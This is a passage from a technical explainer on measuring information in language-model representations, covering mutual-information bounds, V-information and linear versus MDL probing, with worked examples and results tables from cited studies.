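The method in the last row trains one model to predict a variable on its own and another to predict it from its partner, then subtracts the second loss from the first. Comparing an artefact-only model with its null baseline does the same thing. The task was easy here because simple formulas describe the artificial data well, but text is much harder to model.

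Newer estimators have not removed all of these problems. Song and Ermon proposed checks that any good estimator should pass. For example, two independent copies of a pair should carry twice the information of one, and processing a variable should never add information. None of the estimators they tried passed every check on images. *MIST* (2025) describes an estimator trained on examples to predict mutual information. It approximately passes the check that unrelated variables share no information, but it fails the checks on copies and processing. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025) revises the contrastive estimator. As the number of candidates grows, the revised version comes to resemble a family of bounds ranging from the one behind MINE to NWJ, so it may also be unstable when the information is large.

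These failures matter little for next-word prediction, though. BERT-CLS had a gain of about 1 bit, well below the contrastive ceiling of 7 bits, and at 1 bit the variance limit is only 1/n. Zouhar and colleagues could probably have used one of these estimators, but they would have lost the direct comparison with their language models.

### From the reader's loss to a bound

The reader's cross-entropy has an exact relationship to mutual information. Let p(t | r) be the true probability of the target t given the vector r, and q(t | r) the reader's estimate of it. The reader's surprise at one outcome splits into two parts:

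−log q(t | r) = −log p(t | r) + log [p(t | r) / q(t | r)]

Averaged over all pairs, the first part is the entropy that remains once the vector is known. The second is the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the true probabilities and the reader's:

reader's loss = H(T | R) + reader's average KL

Subtracting both sides from H(T) gives

H(T) − reader's loss = I(T; R) − reader's average KL

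A KL divergence is never negative, so the left-hand side is at most I(T; R). Poole and colleagues trace this bound to a 2003 paper by Barber and Agakov. In the four-word example, the cautious reader's KL divergence is the 0.32 bits it failed to recover.

The null baseline's loss, which stands in for H(T) in the gain, also contains an error: the divergence between the true frequencies of the targets and those the baseline has learned. Therefore

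gain = I(T; R) − reader's average KL + baseline's KL

Errors by the reader lower the gain, and errors by the baseline raise it. Suppose the baseline in the four-word example wrongly gives "north" a probability of 0.7 and the other words 0.1 each, so its loss is 2.62 bits instead of 2. The cautious reader's gain is then 2.62 − 1.32 = 1.30 bits, more than the vector contains. The gain is a guaranteed lower bound on the information in the vector only if the baseline is optimal.

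McAllester and Stratos state that a difference of cross-entropies is neither an upper nor a lower bound on mutual information. They still recommend it, because each cross-entropy is an ordinary average, so its sampling error shrinks with the square root of the sample size. For example, if a model never gives a token a probability below e⁻²⁰ and is tested on 100,000 independent tokens, then by their formula the measured loss is within 0.09 nats of the true loss with 95% confidence, however large the mutual information is.

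On real text, the method gave estimates of 120 bits for pairs of related news articles and 55 bits for English sentences and their German translations, but nobody knows the true values. When the pairs were shuffled, so that the true value should be close to zero, the estimates were −2.4 and −2.6 bits. Mutual information can't be negative, so these figures give some idea of the size of the error.

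*It's Easier to Translate out of English than into it* (Bugliarello, Mielke and colleagues, 2020) compares how well a translation model predicts a sentence with how well a language model of the same design predicts it without the source. The paper calls the difference cross-mutual information. It was 98.0 bits per sentence from English into Finnish and 92.1 from Finnish into English. True mutual information is the same in both directions, so the gap of 5.9 bits reflects how well the models predict and the limits of the test sample.

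An artefact-only experiment has a simpler baseline. A researcher can check it by counting the subwords and comparing the entropy of their frequencies with the baseline's loss. When two vectors are compared on the same target, as BERT-CLS and BERT-Avg were, the baseline cancels out of the difference between their gains. The predictors' errors don't cancel, so part of that difference may arise because one vector was easier to learn from. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) includes this dependence on the predictor in its definition of information.

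### Noise, bins and soft entropy

Blurring the vectors makes mutual information with the whole input informative again, because inputs with nearly identical vectors become hard to tell apart. Goldfeld and colleagues did this by adding a small random number to the output of every hidden neuron. I(X; R) then depends on the weights and is roughly the logarithm of the number of clusters that remain distinguishable through the noise. A little noise barely affected a network that classified handwritten digits. It made 50 errors without noise and 51 when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, but about 2,200 at 0.5.

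Accurate estimates took a lot of computation even for small networks. For one plot, the theory required 4 billion samples, but Goldfeld and colleagues used 4 million after checking that adding more didn't change the result. Their error bound grows exponentially with the number of neurons in the layer, so it would be useless for a vector of 768 numbers. The noise was also part of the network during training, so the method is a poor fit for an already trained encoder like BERT.

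Binning takes less computation, but it measures how tightly the vectors cluster, and the result depends on the bin width. In large layers, it may not group different vectors together at all. When Goldfeld and colleagues gave each neuron in the digit classifier just two bins, almost all of the 10,000 test images still had a combination of bins that no other image shared.

Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) adapt binning to large language models in *Learning is Forgetting*. They scale every vector to length 1 and pick 100 random directions. They then share each vector out among these directions, giving the largest shares to those it points towards most closely. Averaging the shares over many tokens gives one distribution for each layer. The entropy of this distribution, called the "soft entropy", is high when the vectors point in many different directions. Dividing it by log 100 puts it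 on a scale from 0 to 1.

To measure information about a token, they subtract the average soft entropy of the vectors that belong to the same token from the soft entropy of all vectors. This score is high if each token's vectors point in similar directions that differ from those of other tokens. They also compute it for sequences of two to four tokens, but stop there because longer sequences occur too rarely to give reliable averages. "Complexity" is the score for the preceding text, including the current token, and "expressivity" is the score for the text that follows.

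During the training of OLMo2 7B, an open language model, expressivity and complexity both rose at first. Complexity then declined, and the ratio of expressivity to complexity moved towards 1. A version with 1 billion parameters showed the same initial rise but little compression afterwards. Across 47 models, a higher ratio correlated with better average results on six benchmarks (0.52). Expressivity alone had almost no correlation with those results (0.08).

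If OLMo2 keeps every prompt distinct, as the injectivity theorem implies for models of its type, its true information about the current token never fell. The method measured a change in how clearly the vectors of different tokens separate by direction, at the coarse resolution of 100 overlapping bins. It ignores the vectors' length. Conklin and colleagues claim only that their estimate supports comparisons when the text stays the same, not that it measures the true entropy of the model's vectors.

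Soft entropy is easier to use than an artefact-only model because it needs no trained reader and only one pass through the text. However, its scores are not in bits and don't measure how well any predictor could recover the next word from a single vector.

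## What quantity does the score measure?

An artefact-only score estimates how much the best reader of a given kind could improve its predictions by using the vector. Mutual information doesn't measure this, because it allows unlimited computation for decoding the vector. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues define a quantity that accounts for the reader's limits. They call it predictive V-information, and later papers often call it usable information.

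### The best reader in a family

V stands for a predictive family, the set of readers that the researcher allows. Each reader f takes either a vector r or a null input ∅, which carries no information about the text, and returns a probability for every possible target. Write f[r](t) for the probability that f gives to target t when it receives r. The family then has two entropies:

Hᵥ(T | ∅) = the lowest average of −log₂ f[∅](t) that any f in V achieves

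Hᵥ(T | R) = the lowest average of −log₂ f[r](t) that any f in V achieves

The averages run over the true distribution of texts, not over a sample. V-information is the difference between the two:

Iᵥ(R → T) = Hᵥ(T | ∅) − Hᵥ(T | R)

In the 2022 experiment, R is the vector from BERT and T is the next subword. The family contains the three-dense-layer network under every possible setting of its weights, and the null input is a vector of zeros. Any other constant would work, because Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues prove in *Conditional probing* that, for a single input, replacing the symbol ∅ with an arbitrary constant leaves the V-information unchanged. The gain of an artefact-only model therefore estimates Iᵥ(R → T).

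### Why a vector can't hurt the best reader

Xu and colleagues require every family to have a property they call "optional ignorance". If a reader in the family returns a distribution P for some input, the family must also contain a reader that returns P for every input, including the null input. Neural networks usually meet this requirement, because training can set the weights on the input to zero. The output then depends only on the biases, the constants that each layer adds.

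Optional ignorance guarantees that V-information is never negative. The best reader for the null input returns some distribution P. The family also contains a reader that returns P for every vector, and its loss is also Hᵥ(T | ∅). The best reader given the vector does at least as well, so Hᵥ(T | R) can't be higher than Hᵥ(T | ∅).

The guarantee fails for some families. Suppose a family for the four-word example has only one reader, which gives each word a probability of 0.25 on a null input but interprets the vector's code backwards. Its loss is 2 bits without the vector and 3.32 bits with it, so the "information" is −1.32 bits. *Move, don't think* (2026), a study of how robots learn to avoid collisions from proximity sensors, deliberately drops optional ignorance because an extra input can make a predictor worse when the training budget is limited, and a negative value would show this.

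### How the answer depends on the family

Adding readers to a family either lowers its two entropies or leaves them unchanged. If the readers can match the overall frequencies of the targets, as networks with output biases can, then Hᵥ(T | ∅) already equals H(T). A larger family then gives at least as much V-information as a smaller one, and neither gives more than the mutual information. If the family contains every possible function, its best reader returns the true probabilities, and V-information equals mutual information.

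Without the condition about frequencies, the V-information can exceed the mutual information. Suppose every reader in the four-word example must put 90% of its probability on one pair of words, either north and south or east and west. With the vector, the best reader gives the right word a probability of 0.45 and has a loss of 1.15 bits. Without the vector, it puts the 90% on the wrong pair half the time, and its average loss is 2.74 bits. The V-information is therefore about 1.6 bits, although the vector has only 1 bit of mutual information with the word.

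Xu and colleagues give a practical example of how the usable information in a representation depends on the predictor family. Some methods train a representation to hide a sensitive attribute, such as race or gender, from an "adversary" network trained to predict it. On three datasets, these representations hid the attribute well from the kind of adversary used in training, but other kinds could still recover it.

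V-information also depends on the direction of prediction, whereas mutual information is the same both ways. Modern cryptography assumes that some functions are easy to compute but very hard to reverse. Let h be such a function, and let the family contain every program that runs in a reasonable time. Some program in the family can predict h(x) perfectly from x, but none can predict more than almost nothing about x from h(x).

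### Encrypted messages

A theorem called the data-processing inequality states that computation can't increase mutual information. For any function g applied to X,

I(g(X); T) ≤ I(X; T)

Xu and colleagues show with encrypted messages why V-information behaves differently. Suppose that X is a message encrypted with RSA, a widely used method, and T is its topic. Someone with the public key and unlimited computing time could recover the original text, so the encrypted and original versions have the same mutual information with the topic. A practical text classifier, however, learns almost nothing from the encrypted version. If g is the decryption,

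Iᵥ(g(X) → T) > Iᵥ(X → T) ≈ 0

Decrypting the message increases the V-information. The vector of two signs described earlier is a smaller example. A reader limited to weighted sums gets nothing from the two numbers, but it gets the full bit from their product. BERT does this kind of processing on a larger scale. Its vector can't have more mutual information with the next word than the prefix has, but it can have more usable information for a small reader.

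V-information can therefore differ between representations that have the same mutual information. Xu and colleagues tested this with videos of two handwritten digits moving according to fixed rules. Every pair of frames had the same mutual information, so mutual information could not show which frames were close together in time. V-information, estimated with an image-prediction network, was enough to recover the order of frames less than nine steps apart, although the estimates were irregular because the network tended to overfit.

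Researchers disagree about how to describe the increase. Xu and colleagues write that computation can create usable information. Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024), in *Data Checklist*, hold that processing only makes existing information more usable. They differ only in wording, since both agree that processing can increase V-information but not mutual information.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) develops a related theory for observers with limited computing time. One example is a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a random seed of k bits into a longer string of n bits. The seed determines the string, so the string's entropy is only k bits. Finzi and colleagues prove that the string is still almost as unpredictable as n random bits to an observer that can't reverse the generator in a reasonable time. Their theory also counts the length of the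 program an observer needs to predict the data, and they call this length "epiplexity". V-information doesn't count program length, so a predictor with a billion weights and one with ten get the same score if they predict equally well.

### Why a redundant vector improved the fusion model

BERT computed each vector in the 2022 experiment from the prefix, which the fusion model also received. Anyone who knows the prefix and has BERT can calculate the vector, so the vector adds nothing to the mutual information:

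I(next word; vector | prefix) = H(next word | prefix) − H(next word | prefix, vector) = 0

This is exactly zero, yet adding the vector lowered the loss by about 0.08 bits per subword. The LSTM doesn't use the prefix perfectly, and the vector contains the results of computation that the LSTM can't do itself. Zouhar and colleagues report 13 million parameters for their LSTM and 110 million for BERT. BERT was also trained on much more text.

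The theory accounts for these two advantages differently. V-information is defined using the best possible weights for the LSTM, which might take unlimited text to find, so what BERT learned in its own training helps only if the LSTM lacks the capacity to store it. In a real experiment with 100,000 sentences, what BERT learned also makes up for text that the LSTM never saw. Zouhar and colleagues found that the benefit of fusion shrank as they added training data, which is expected if part of the benefit came from making up for this missing text.

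Zouhar and colleagues tried to reduce the LSTM's dependence on the vector by withholding it more and more often during training. But performance worsened at each step and ended at the level of a model that had never received the vector.

The vector may also help by restoring information about earlier words that the LSTM has partly lost. A vector computed from the beginning of the prefix helped more than one computed from the end, and LSTMs are known to keep only a rough record of distant words. Zouhar and colleagues leave open whether the improvement came from BERT's knowledge of meaning or from giving the LSTM information about the earlier text a second time. Their tests on other kinds of text don't settle the question. The gain was 0.04 bits on books, 0.07 on news and 0.09 on stories, compared with 0.08 on Wikipedia. If BERT's broader training data were the main reason for the gain, the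 gain should have been larger on all three than on Wikipedia.

### Alone or beyond a baseline

Hewitt and colleagues extend V-information to cases like the fusion model, in which the reader already has another source of information. If B is that source, the conditional V-information is

Iᵥ(R → T | B) = Hᵥ(T | B) − Hᵥ(T | B, R)

To estimate it, they train one reader on B and R joined end to end and another on B joined to a vector of zeros, then take the difference in loss. The fusion model's 0.08 bits is an estimate of this kind, with the prefix as B. The artefact-only model's 0.97 bits is an estimate of Iᵥ(R → T).

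A high gain alone doesn't imply a high gain beyond a baseline, or the reverse. In the four-word example, suppose the baseline shows whether the word is in the pair north and south or the pair east and west. A vector that stores only this information has a gain of 1 bit alone and 0 bits beyond the baseline. A vector that separates north and east from south and west also has a gain of 1 bit alone, but it adds 1 bit to the baseline because the two together identify the word. The gain beyond a baseline can also be larger than the gain alone. For example, an encrypted message alone is useless to most predictors, but it is useful to one that has the key in its baseline and can apply it.

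Many probing studies use a simpler method, training one reader on the representation and another on the baseline, then subtracting the second score from the first. This lowers the result when the representation lacks something that the baseline already provides. A reader that receives both vectors can always ignore the baseline, so the ideal conditional V-information is never lower than this difference, and it can be much higher.

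Hewitt and colleagues compared the two methods on RoBERTa, a BERT-like encoder with 12 layers above its word vectors. They trained linear probes to predict which of 17 parts of speech each word was. The baseline was the word's vector before RoBERTa added any context.

| RoBERTa layer | Separate scores subtracted (bits) | Conditional V-information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.219 | 0.226 |
| 12 | 0.175 | 0.219 |

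The conditional measure hardly changes between layers 4 and 12 of RoBERTa, so the last layer keeps almost all of what the context contributes about parts of speech. Subtracting the separate scores suggests that a fifth of this information is lost, because information that the word's own vector already supplied becomes harder to extract.

### Which parts of a long context are usable?

O'Connor and Andreas (2021), in *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, applied the same idea to text instead of vectors. They asked what a language model gains from distant words when it already has the recent ones. Their opening example is a text that includes a user's hashed password, a scrambled version that is easy to compute from the password but hard to reverse. The hash narrows the password to a few possibilities, but no known efficient predictor could use it to predict the password.

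They trained transformers with the architecture of GPT-2 from scratch on WikiText-103, which has about 103 million words. One model received an extra 512 tokens of earlier text, and another did not. Further models received the extra text after O'Connor and Andreas had damaged it, for instance by shuffling its words. They then calculated how much of the benefit each kind of damage removed:

share removed = (loss with damaged text − loss with intact text) / (loss without the text − loss with intact text)

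O'Connor and Andreas trained a separate model for each kind of damage, using text damaged in the same way. Otherwise a model might have done badly merely because the text looked unfamiliar. When they damaged the text only at test time, deleting words did far more harm.

| Change to the extra 512 tokens | Share removed, next 256 tokens | Share removed, following 256 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle all the words | 41% | 84% |
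| Shuffle words within groups of three | 14% | 41% |
| Shuffle the order of sentences | 17% | 14% |
| Keep only names and quantities | 39% | 31% |
| Substitute the 512 tokens before them | 55% | 69% |

The last row counts against the idea that distant text only indicates the topic, since the substitute usually came from the same article. Deleting everything except the nouns removed only 20% of the benefit over the next 256 tokens.

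These are percentages of a small gain, since extending the context from 256 to 768 tokens lowered perplexity by about 4%, or 0.06 bits per token. The models were also tiny by current standards, and a larger model might make more use of word order in distant text.

For the more distant predictions, a model that received only the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs of the extra text did better than the model that received all of it. This shouldn't be possible if the score measures how much information the text contains, because deleting words can't add information, and a good enough model could ignore the other words.

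### From the ideal quantity to a trained reader

V-information describes the best reader in the family, but an experiment measures the reader that training happened to find. Leaving aside the error from a finite test sample,

measured gain = Iᵥ(R → T) − reader's shortfall + baseline's shortfall

where each shortfall is the difference between the trained predictor's loss and the lowest loss possible in its family. If the reader's shortfall is large enough, the measured gain is negative.

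In the four-word example, the cautious reader's measured gain was 0.68 bits, which is 0.32 bits less than the vector stores. The shortfall could come from training or from the limits of the reader's family. If the family includes a reader that puts all its probability on the correct pair, the V-information is 1 bit and training failed to capture 0.32 bits of it. If no reader in the family can put more than 80% of its probability on a pair, the V-information is 0.68 bits and training succeeded completely.

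O'Connor and Andreas attribute their impossible result to overfitting, in which a model learns patterns in its training text that don't recur elsewhere. Their model's perplexity differed by about 11% between training text and new text, and the shorter context may have given it less to memorise. When they filled the freed space with nouns and verbs from further back, the more distant predictions became slightly worse, which fits this explanation. Hewitt and colleagues' tables show a smaller anomaly, in which giving a probe RoBERTa's word vectors in addition to layer 4 raised its loss on a sentiment task from 0.545 to 0.549 bits, although the probe could have ignored the word vectors.

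Longer training can make the estimate worse. In *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021) trained four language models to classify whether one sentence follows from another. After ten passes through the data, the estimated V-information was at its lowest for all four, although accuracy on new examples had fallen only slightly. The models had assigned lower probability to the right answers before they began predicting wrong ones. Because small errors are normal, Zhang and colleagues count an estimate as evidence of usable information only if it exceeds 0.01 bits.

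The value for a single example can be negative without indicating an error. Ethayarajh and colleagues define "pointwise" V-information as the gain on one example, and only its average has to be non-negative. For the sentence "Wash you!", which the dataset labels ungrammatical, BERT's value was −4.6 bits. This means BERT gave the correct label about 1/25 of the probability given by a model that was not shown the sentence.

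Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the error that comes from having a limited sample. It belongs to a type called "probably approximately correct", or PAC, because it limits the size of the error with a stated probability. Let Îᵥ be the V-information calculated from N independent pairs, using the readers that fit those pairs best. With probability at least 1 − 2δ,

|Iᵥ − Îᵥ| ≤ 4C + 2B √(2 ln(1/δ) / N)

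The readers' log probabilities must all lie between −B and B, which prevents a few extremely improbable outcomes from dominating the average. δ is the accepted risk of a bad sample, and it counts twice because the calculation involves two entropies. C is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how easily the family fits noise. Each pair gets a random sign, +1 or −1, and C is the average strength of the match between these signs and the log probabilities of the reader that fits them best. For simple families, C typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N.

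With B = 20 nats, 100,000 pairs and 95% confidence, the second term alone is 0.34 nats, or about half a bit, which is large compared with a gain of about 1 bit. The first term may be much larger, because a network large enough to memorise its training pairs can match the random signs almost perfectly. In that case the bound is too loose to be useful.

The bound also assumes that training finds the best fit and that the researcher measures the loss on the training pairs. Most experiments measure it on new text. This gives a much more precise figure for the trained reader, with no need for C, but doesn't show how far that reader is from the best in its family. Finzi and colleagues mention restricting a family to the models that a given training procedure can reach. That would bring the definition closer to what experiments measure, but the result would depend on the training procedure as well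 as the network's design.

### Comparing two representations

Two vectors with the same gain may contain different information about the target. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, use conditional V-information to detect this. They count two representations as functionally similar, for a given target and family, if neither adds usable information to the other:

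Iᵥ(R₁ → T | R₂) = Iᵥ(R₂ → T | R₁) = 0

Their estimates come from "stitching". They take the part of one network that turns its representation R₂ into a prediction, and train a small map that converts another network's representation R₁ into a suitable input for it. Any increase in loss over using R₂ itself is their estimate of the usable information that R₂ has and R₁ lacks. The test must run in both directions because one representation may contain everything in the other and more.

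Almudévar and Ortega also measured how well a map from one representation can reconstruct another. They compared 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 trained image classifiers. For every pair, similarity was lowest when the map could only rotate or reflect the vectors, higher when it could also rescale them, and highest when it could be any linear map plus a constant. Two representations can therefore score as different under a restricted map and nearly identical under a more flexible one. CKA and RSA, two popular similarity measures that require no training, closely tracked the reconstruction score for rotation with rescaling (R² of 0.94 and 0.91), though Almudévar and Ortega checked this only in simple fully connected networks.

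The same method could show whether BERT-Avg contains anything about the next word that BERT-CLS lacks, which their separate gains can't show. But Almudévar and Ortega tested only image classifiers, none of them transformers.

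## How does it compare with linear probing?

Many researchers train a linear probe to find out what a vector stores. The probe predicts a label from weighted sums of the vector's numbers. Like an artefact-only model, it is a reader trained on the representation alone. The two usually differ in what the reader can compute and in what it predicts, and either difference can change the result.

### A linear probe step by step

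Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to recognise parts of speech from the vectors of ELMo, an LSTM encoder. They ran about 40,000 sentences from the Penn Treebank corpus through the frozen encoder and kept one vector h of 1,024 numbers for each word. The corpus's annotators had marked each word with one of 45 parts of speech.

A linear probe has 1,024 weights for each of the 45 labels. To score label k, it multiplies each number in h by the matching weight, adds up the products and adds a constant:

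score(k) = aₖ · h + bₖ

The softmax function then turns the 45 scores into probabilities:

p(k | h) = e^score(k) / Σⱼ e^score(j)

With only three labels and scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities would be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Training adjusts the weights to lower the cross-entropy on the annotated words. The researcher then counts how often the most probable label is correct in new sentences. For this probe, it was correct 97.2% of the time.

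The whole probe has 46,080 weights (45 × 1,024) and 45 constants. Zouhar and colleagues' artefact-only model has about 6.3 million weights in its last step alone, which connects 768 units to 8,192 subwords.

| | Linear probe | Artefact-only model |
|---|---|---|
| What the reader may compute | One weighted sum per label | Any function that its three layers of 768 units can express |
| What it predicts | A label, such as a part of speech | The next subword |
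| Are labels needed? | Yes, usually from human annotators | No, the text supplies the answers |
| Usual score | Accuracy, in per cent | Perplexity, or gain in bits per subword |
| What success implies | The vector has information about the label, and weighted sums can recover it | The vector has information that helps to predict the next word, but the score doesn't show what kind |
| What failure may mean | The information is missing, weighted sums can't recover it, or the probe had too little training data | The information is missing, this reader can't recover it, or it doesn't affect the next word |

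A linear reader can also predict words, and a large network can also predict labels. When a study changes both the reader and the target, you can't tell which change caused a different result.

The scores also differ in that accuracy, unlike loss, ignores how confident a probe is. Suppose there are two labels, and one probe always gives the correct label a probability of 0.6 while another gives it 0.99. Both are 100% accurate, but their losses are 0.74 and 0.01 bits. Researchers can report a linear probe's gain in bits too, which makes the comparison with an artefact-only model easier.

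### A bit that a linear probe can't find

Let a and b be independent random bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The vector's first entry is a, and its second is a XOR b, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match.

| First number: a | Second number: a XOR b | b |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |

Each row has a different pair of numbers, so the vector determines b completely. A linear probe for b computes

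score = w₁ · a + w₂ · (a XOR b) + c

The scores of the two rows with b = 1 add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2c, and so do the scores of the two rows with b = 0. The average score is therefore the same for both values of b, whatever the weights. Cross-entropy is lowest when both weights are zero and each value of b gets a probability of 0.5, which gives a loss of 1 bit and a gain of zero.

Accuracy would be less reliable here. A linear rule that predicts b = 1 whenever either number is 1 is right in three rows out of four, although minimising cross-entropy doesn't produce that rule.

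A small nonlinear reader recovers the whole bit. It needs only two hidden units with the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Write s for the sum of the vector's two numbers. Then

b = ReLU(s) − 2 · ReLU(s − 1)

The sum is 0 or 2 when b = 0 and 1 when b = 1, and the formula gives the right answer each time.

A reader trained to predict text may not learn to find b, even if it has the capacity to. If a alone determines the next word, finding b doesn't reduce the loss. If b decides between two equally likely words at one position in ten, finding it reduces the loss by an average of 0.1 bits per word. A nonlinear probe trained on labels for b would score a full bit in both cases.

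### Should a probe be weak or strong?

The XOR example is a reason to use a strong probe, but it can be unclear why a strong probe succeeds. It may label words correctly because the vector represents their parts of speech, or because the vector only identifies each word and the probe has memorised the usual part of speech of thousands of words.

Hewitt and Liang designed "control tasks" to measure how easily a probe can memorise. They gave each word a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word occurred, so "dog" might always count as an adverb. These labels follow no grammatical pattern, so a probe can learn them only by identifying each word and memorising its label. A probe's "selectivity" is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

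| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe is 0.1 percentage points more accurate than the linear one on the real task and more than 21 points more accurate on the random one. Hewitt and Liang conclude that its small advantage on the real task may come from its greater capacity to memorise. They recommend probes with high accuracy and high selectivity, which in their tests were usually linear or very small. Dropout, a common way to limit a probe by randomly switching off units during training, did not reliably help.

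Hewitt and Liang also found a case where a linear-style probe was not enough. In finding the word on which each word depends grammatically, the simplest probe scored 89.0% and one with two hidden layers scored 93.9%. The stronger probe was less selective, at 1.9 against 6.6, but they accept that the simple one may be unable to extract some information about sentence structure.

Pimentel and colleagues argue for the opposite policy of using the most accurate probe available. Even a strong probe gets its information about each sentence only from the vector, so using a weaker probe only loosens the lower bound on mutual information. On this view, there is no difference between a probe that has learned the task and a vector that encodes the answer.

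They also object to the control task. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task always gives it the same label. The ideal solution is a lookup table that guesses the most common label for unfamiliar words. Choosing probes for selectivity therefore favours those that memorise badly, although memorising words is part of knowing a language.

In company names like "Environmental Systems Co.", the nonlinear probe often labelled "Systems" as a plural proper noun, while the linear probe usually got it right. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the nonlinear probe combined separate signs of a plural and of a name in a way that misrepresents the encoder. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the nonlinear probe makes fewer mistakes overall, so it is less likely to mislead.

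Their advice was hard to follow even in their own experiments. For each estimate, they trained 50 probes of varying size and kept the best. They compared the vectors of a multilingual BERT with those of fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence. For parts of speech, BERT had the higher estimate in only five of eleven languages, and in Turkish its estimate was 0.13 bits lower. The true difference can't be negative if BERT's vectors identify the word, so even the best of 50 probes was far enough from ideal to reverse the comparison. For grammatical relations between words, BERT had the higher estimate in all eleven languages. The largest difference was 0.55 bits, in English, which is 12% of the entropy of the labels.

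A perfect probe would measure mutual information, which reveals nothing about BERT if every sentence has its own set of vectors. Pimentel and colleagues accept this and suggest that researchers work out how to measure "ease of extraction" instead. The strongest probe gives the best evidence that information is present, but comparing how accessible that information is requires a fixed family of probes. V-information makes the choice of family explicit.

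Selectivity also depends on more than accessibility. A linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%) but more selective (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer rely more on word identity, which is easier to recover there. This may be right, but a probe could also be more selective on a layer just because words are harder to identify there, even if the layer represents parts of speech no better.

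*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that a representation can't contain information about random labels. Its probe, which works by prompting the language model, scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on real parts of speech. Judged by this gap, called selectivity, it was the worst probe in the study, which contradicted the study's other results. The assumption is wrong in terms of mutual information, because a control label depends only on the word, so any vector that identifies the word also determines the label.

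Researchers still use control tasks, and now adapt them to the shortcut they suspect. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether inserting an internal state from a model's written reasoning into another computation will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising the position. The control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, so that position still predicts the label but nothing else about the state does. All 50 probes in the main results beat this control. Their probability of ranking a successful state above an unsuccessful one exceeded the control's by an average of 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

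### Scoring the effort of learning

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, propose measuring how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy, instead of limiting its size in advance. They treat probing as a communication problem. A sender has the vectors and their labels, a receiver has only the vectors, and the sender must transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. If both already had a trained probe, the number of bits needed would be the probe's total cross-entropy on the labels. The receiver has no such probe, so the total number of bits, called the "description length", must also account for the probe.

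One method, the variational code, sends the probe's weights along with the labels. Training balances the bits needed for the weights against the bits needed for the labels. Weights that can vary without affecting the predictions need little precision, so they take few bits. The method also removes units that save fewer bits on the labels than their weights require.

The other way, the online code, sends the labels in blocks and never sends the probe's weights. The sender transmits the first block without a probe, using log₂ K bits per label for K possible labels. Both sides then train the same probe on that block and use it to encode the next one, retraining on everything sent so far before each new block. If the probe learns quickly, labels take few bits to encode after only a few blocks.

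Suppose there are 1,000 labels of four kinds, sent in blocks of 100, 300 and 600. With one representation, the probe's loss falls to 1 bit after 100 examples and 0.5 bits after 400. With another, it is still 1.9 bits after 100 but also reaches 0.5 after 400. The description lengths are

100 × 2 + 300 × 1 + 600 × 0.5 = 800 bits

100 × 2 + 300 × 1.9 + 600 × 0.5 = 1,070 bits

The final probes are equally good, but the second representation is harder to learn from.

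Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment with a probe that had two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Layer 0 of ELMo represents each word without its context.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy: real task / control | Description length in kilobits: real task / control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% / 96.3% | 163 / 267 |
| 1 | 97.5% / 91.9% | 85 / 470 |
| 2 | 97.3% / 89.4% | 103 / 612 |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random labels than on the real part-of-speech labels. This makes sense because the random labels depend only on the word, while the real ones also depend on context. But the random labels took far more bits to transmit. The variational code also shrank the probe's two hidden layers to 33 and 49 units for the real labels, but only to 214 and 137 for the random ones.

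Description length was also more stable than accuracy. Across ten sizes and depths of probe, accuracy at layer 0 was higher for the random labels in eight cases, whereas description length was shorter for the real task in all ten. Retraining with a different random seed could change which of layers 1 and 2 had the higher accuracy, but not which had the shorter description length.

The measure also separated ELMo from a copy with random weights above layer 0. For parts of speech at layer 1, accuracy was 97.8% for the trained encoder and 95.7% for the random one, while the online code was 192 kilobits for the trained encoder and 294 for the random one. The one exception was at layer 2 in a task about whether two phrases refer to the same thing. There the variational code was slightly shorter for the random encoder, at 54.3 kilobits against 56.8, though the online code was shorter for the trained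 one.

Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, argue that the test data may be at fault, not the ordinary probe. In one dataset of English web text, memorising the training labels was enough to classify 90% of the test words. When they removed those words, a linear probe scored 79.7% on BERT's vectors and 25.9% on those of a BERT with random weights. The pattern held in most of their 17 datasets. One exception was a set of difficult pronouns, where the probe scored 48.4% on BERT's vectors and 49.7% on those of the random-weight BERT.

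However, the drops they report imply scores on web text of about 94% and 63% before the filtering, so the linear probe already separated the encoders. Their random encoder was also a weaker baseline, because all its weights were random, whereas the random ELMo kept its trained word vectors.

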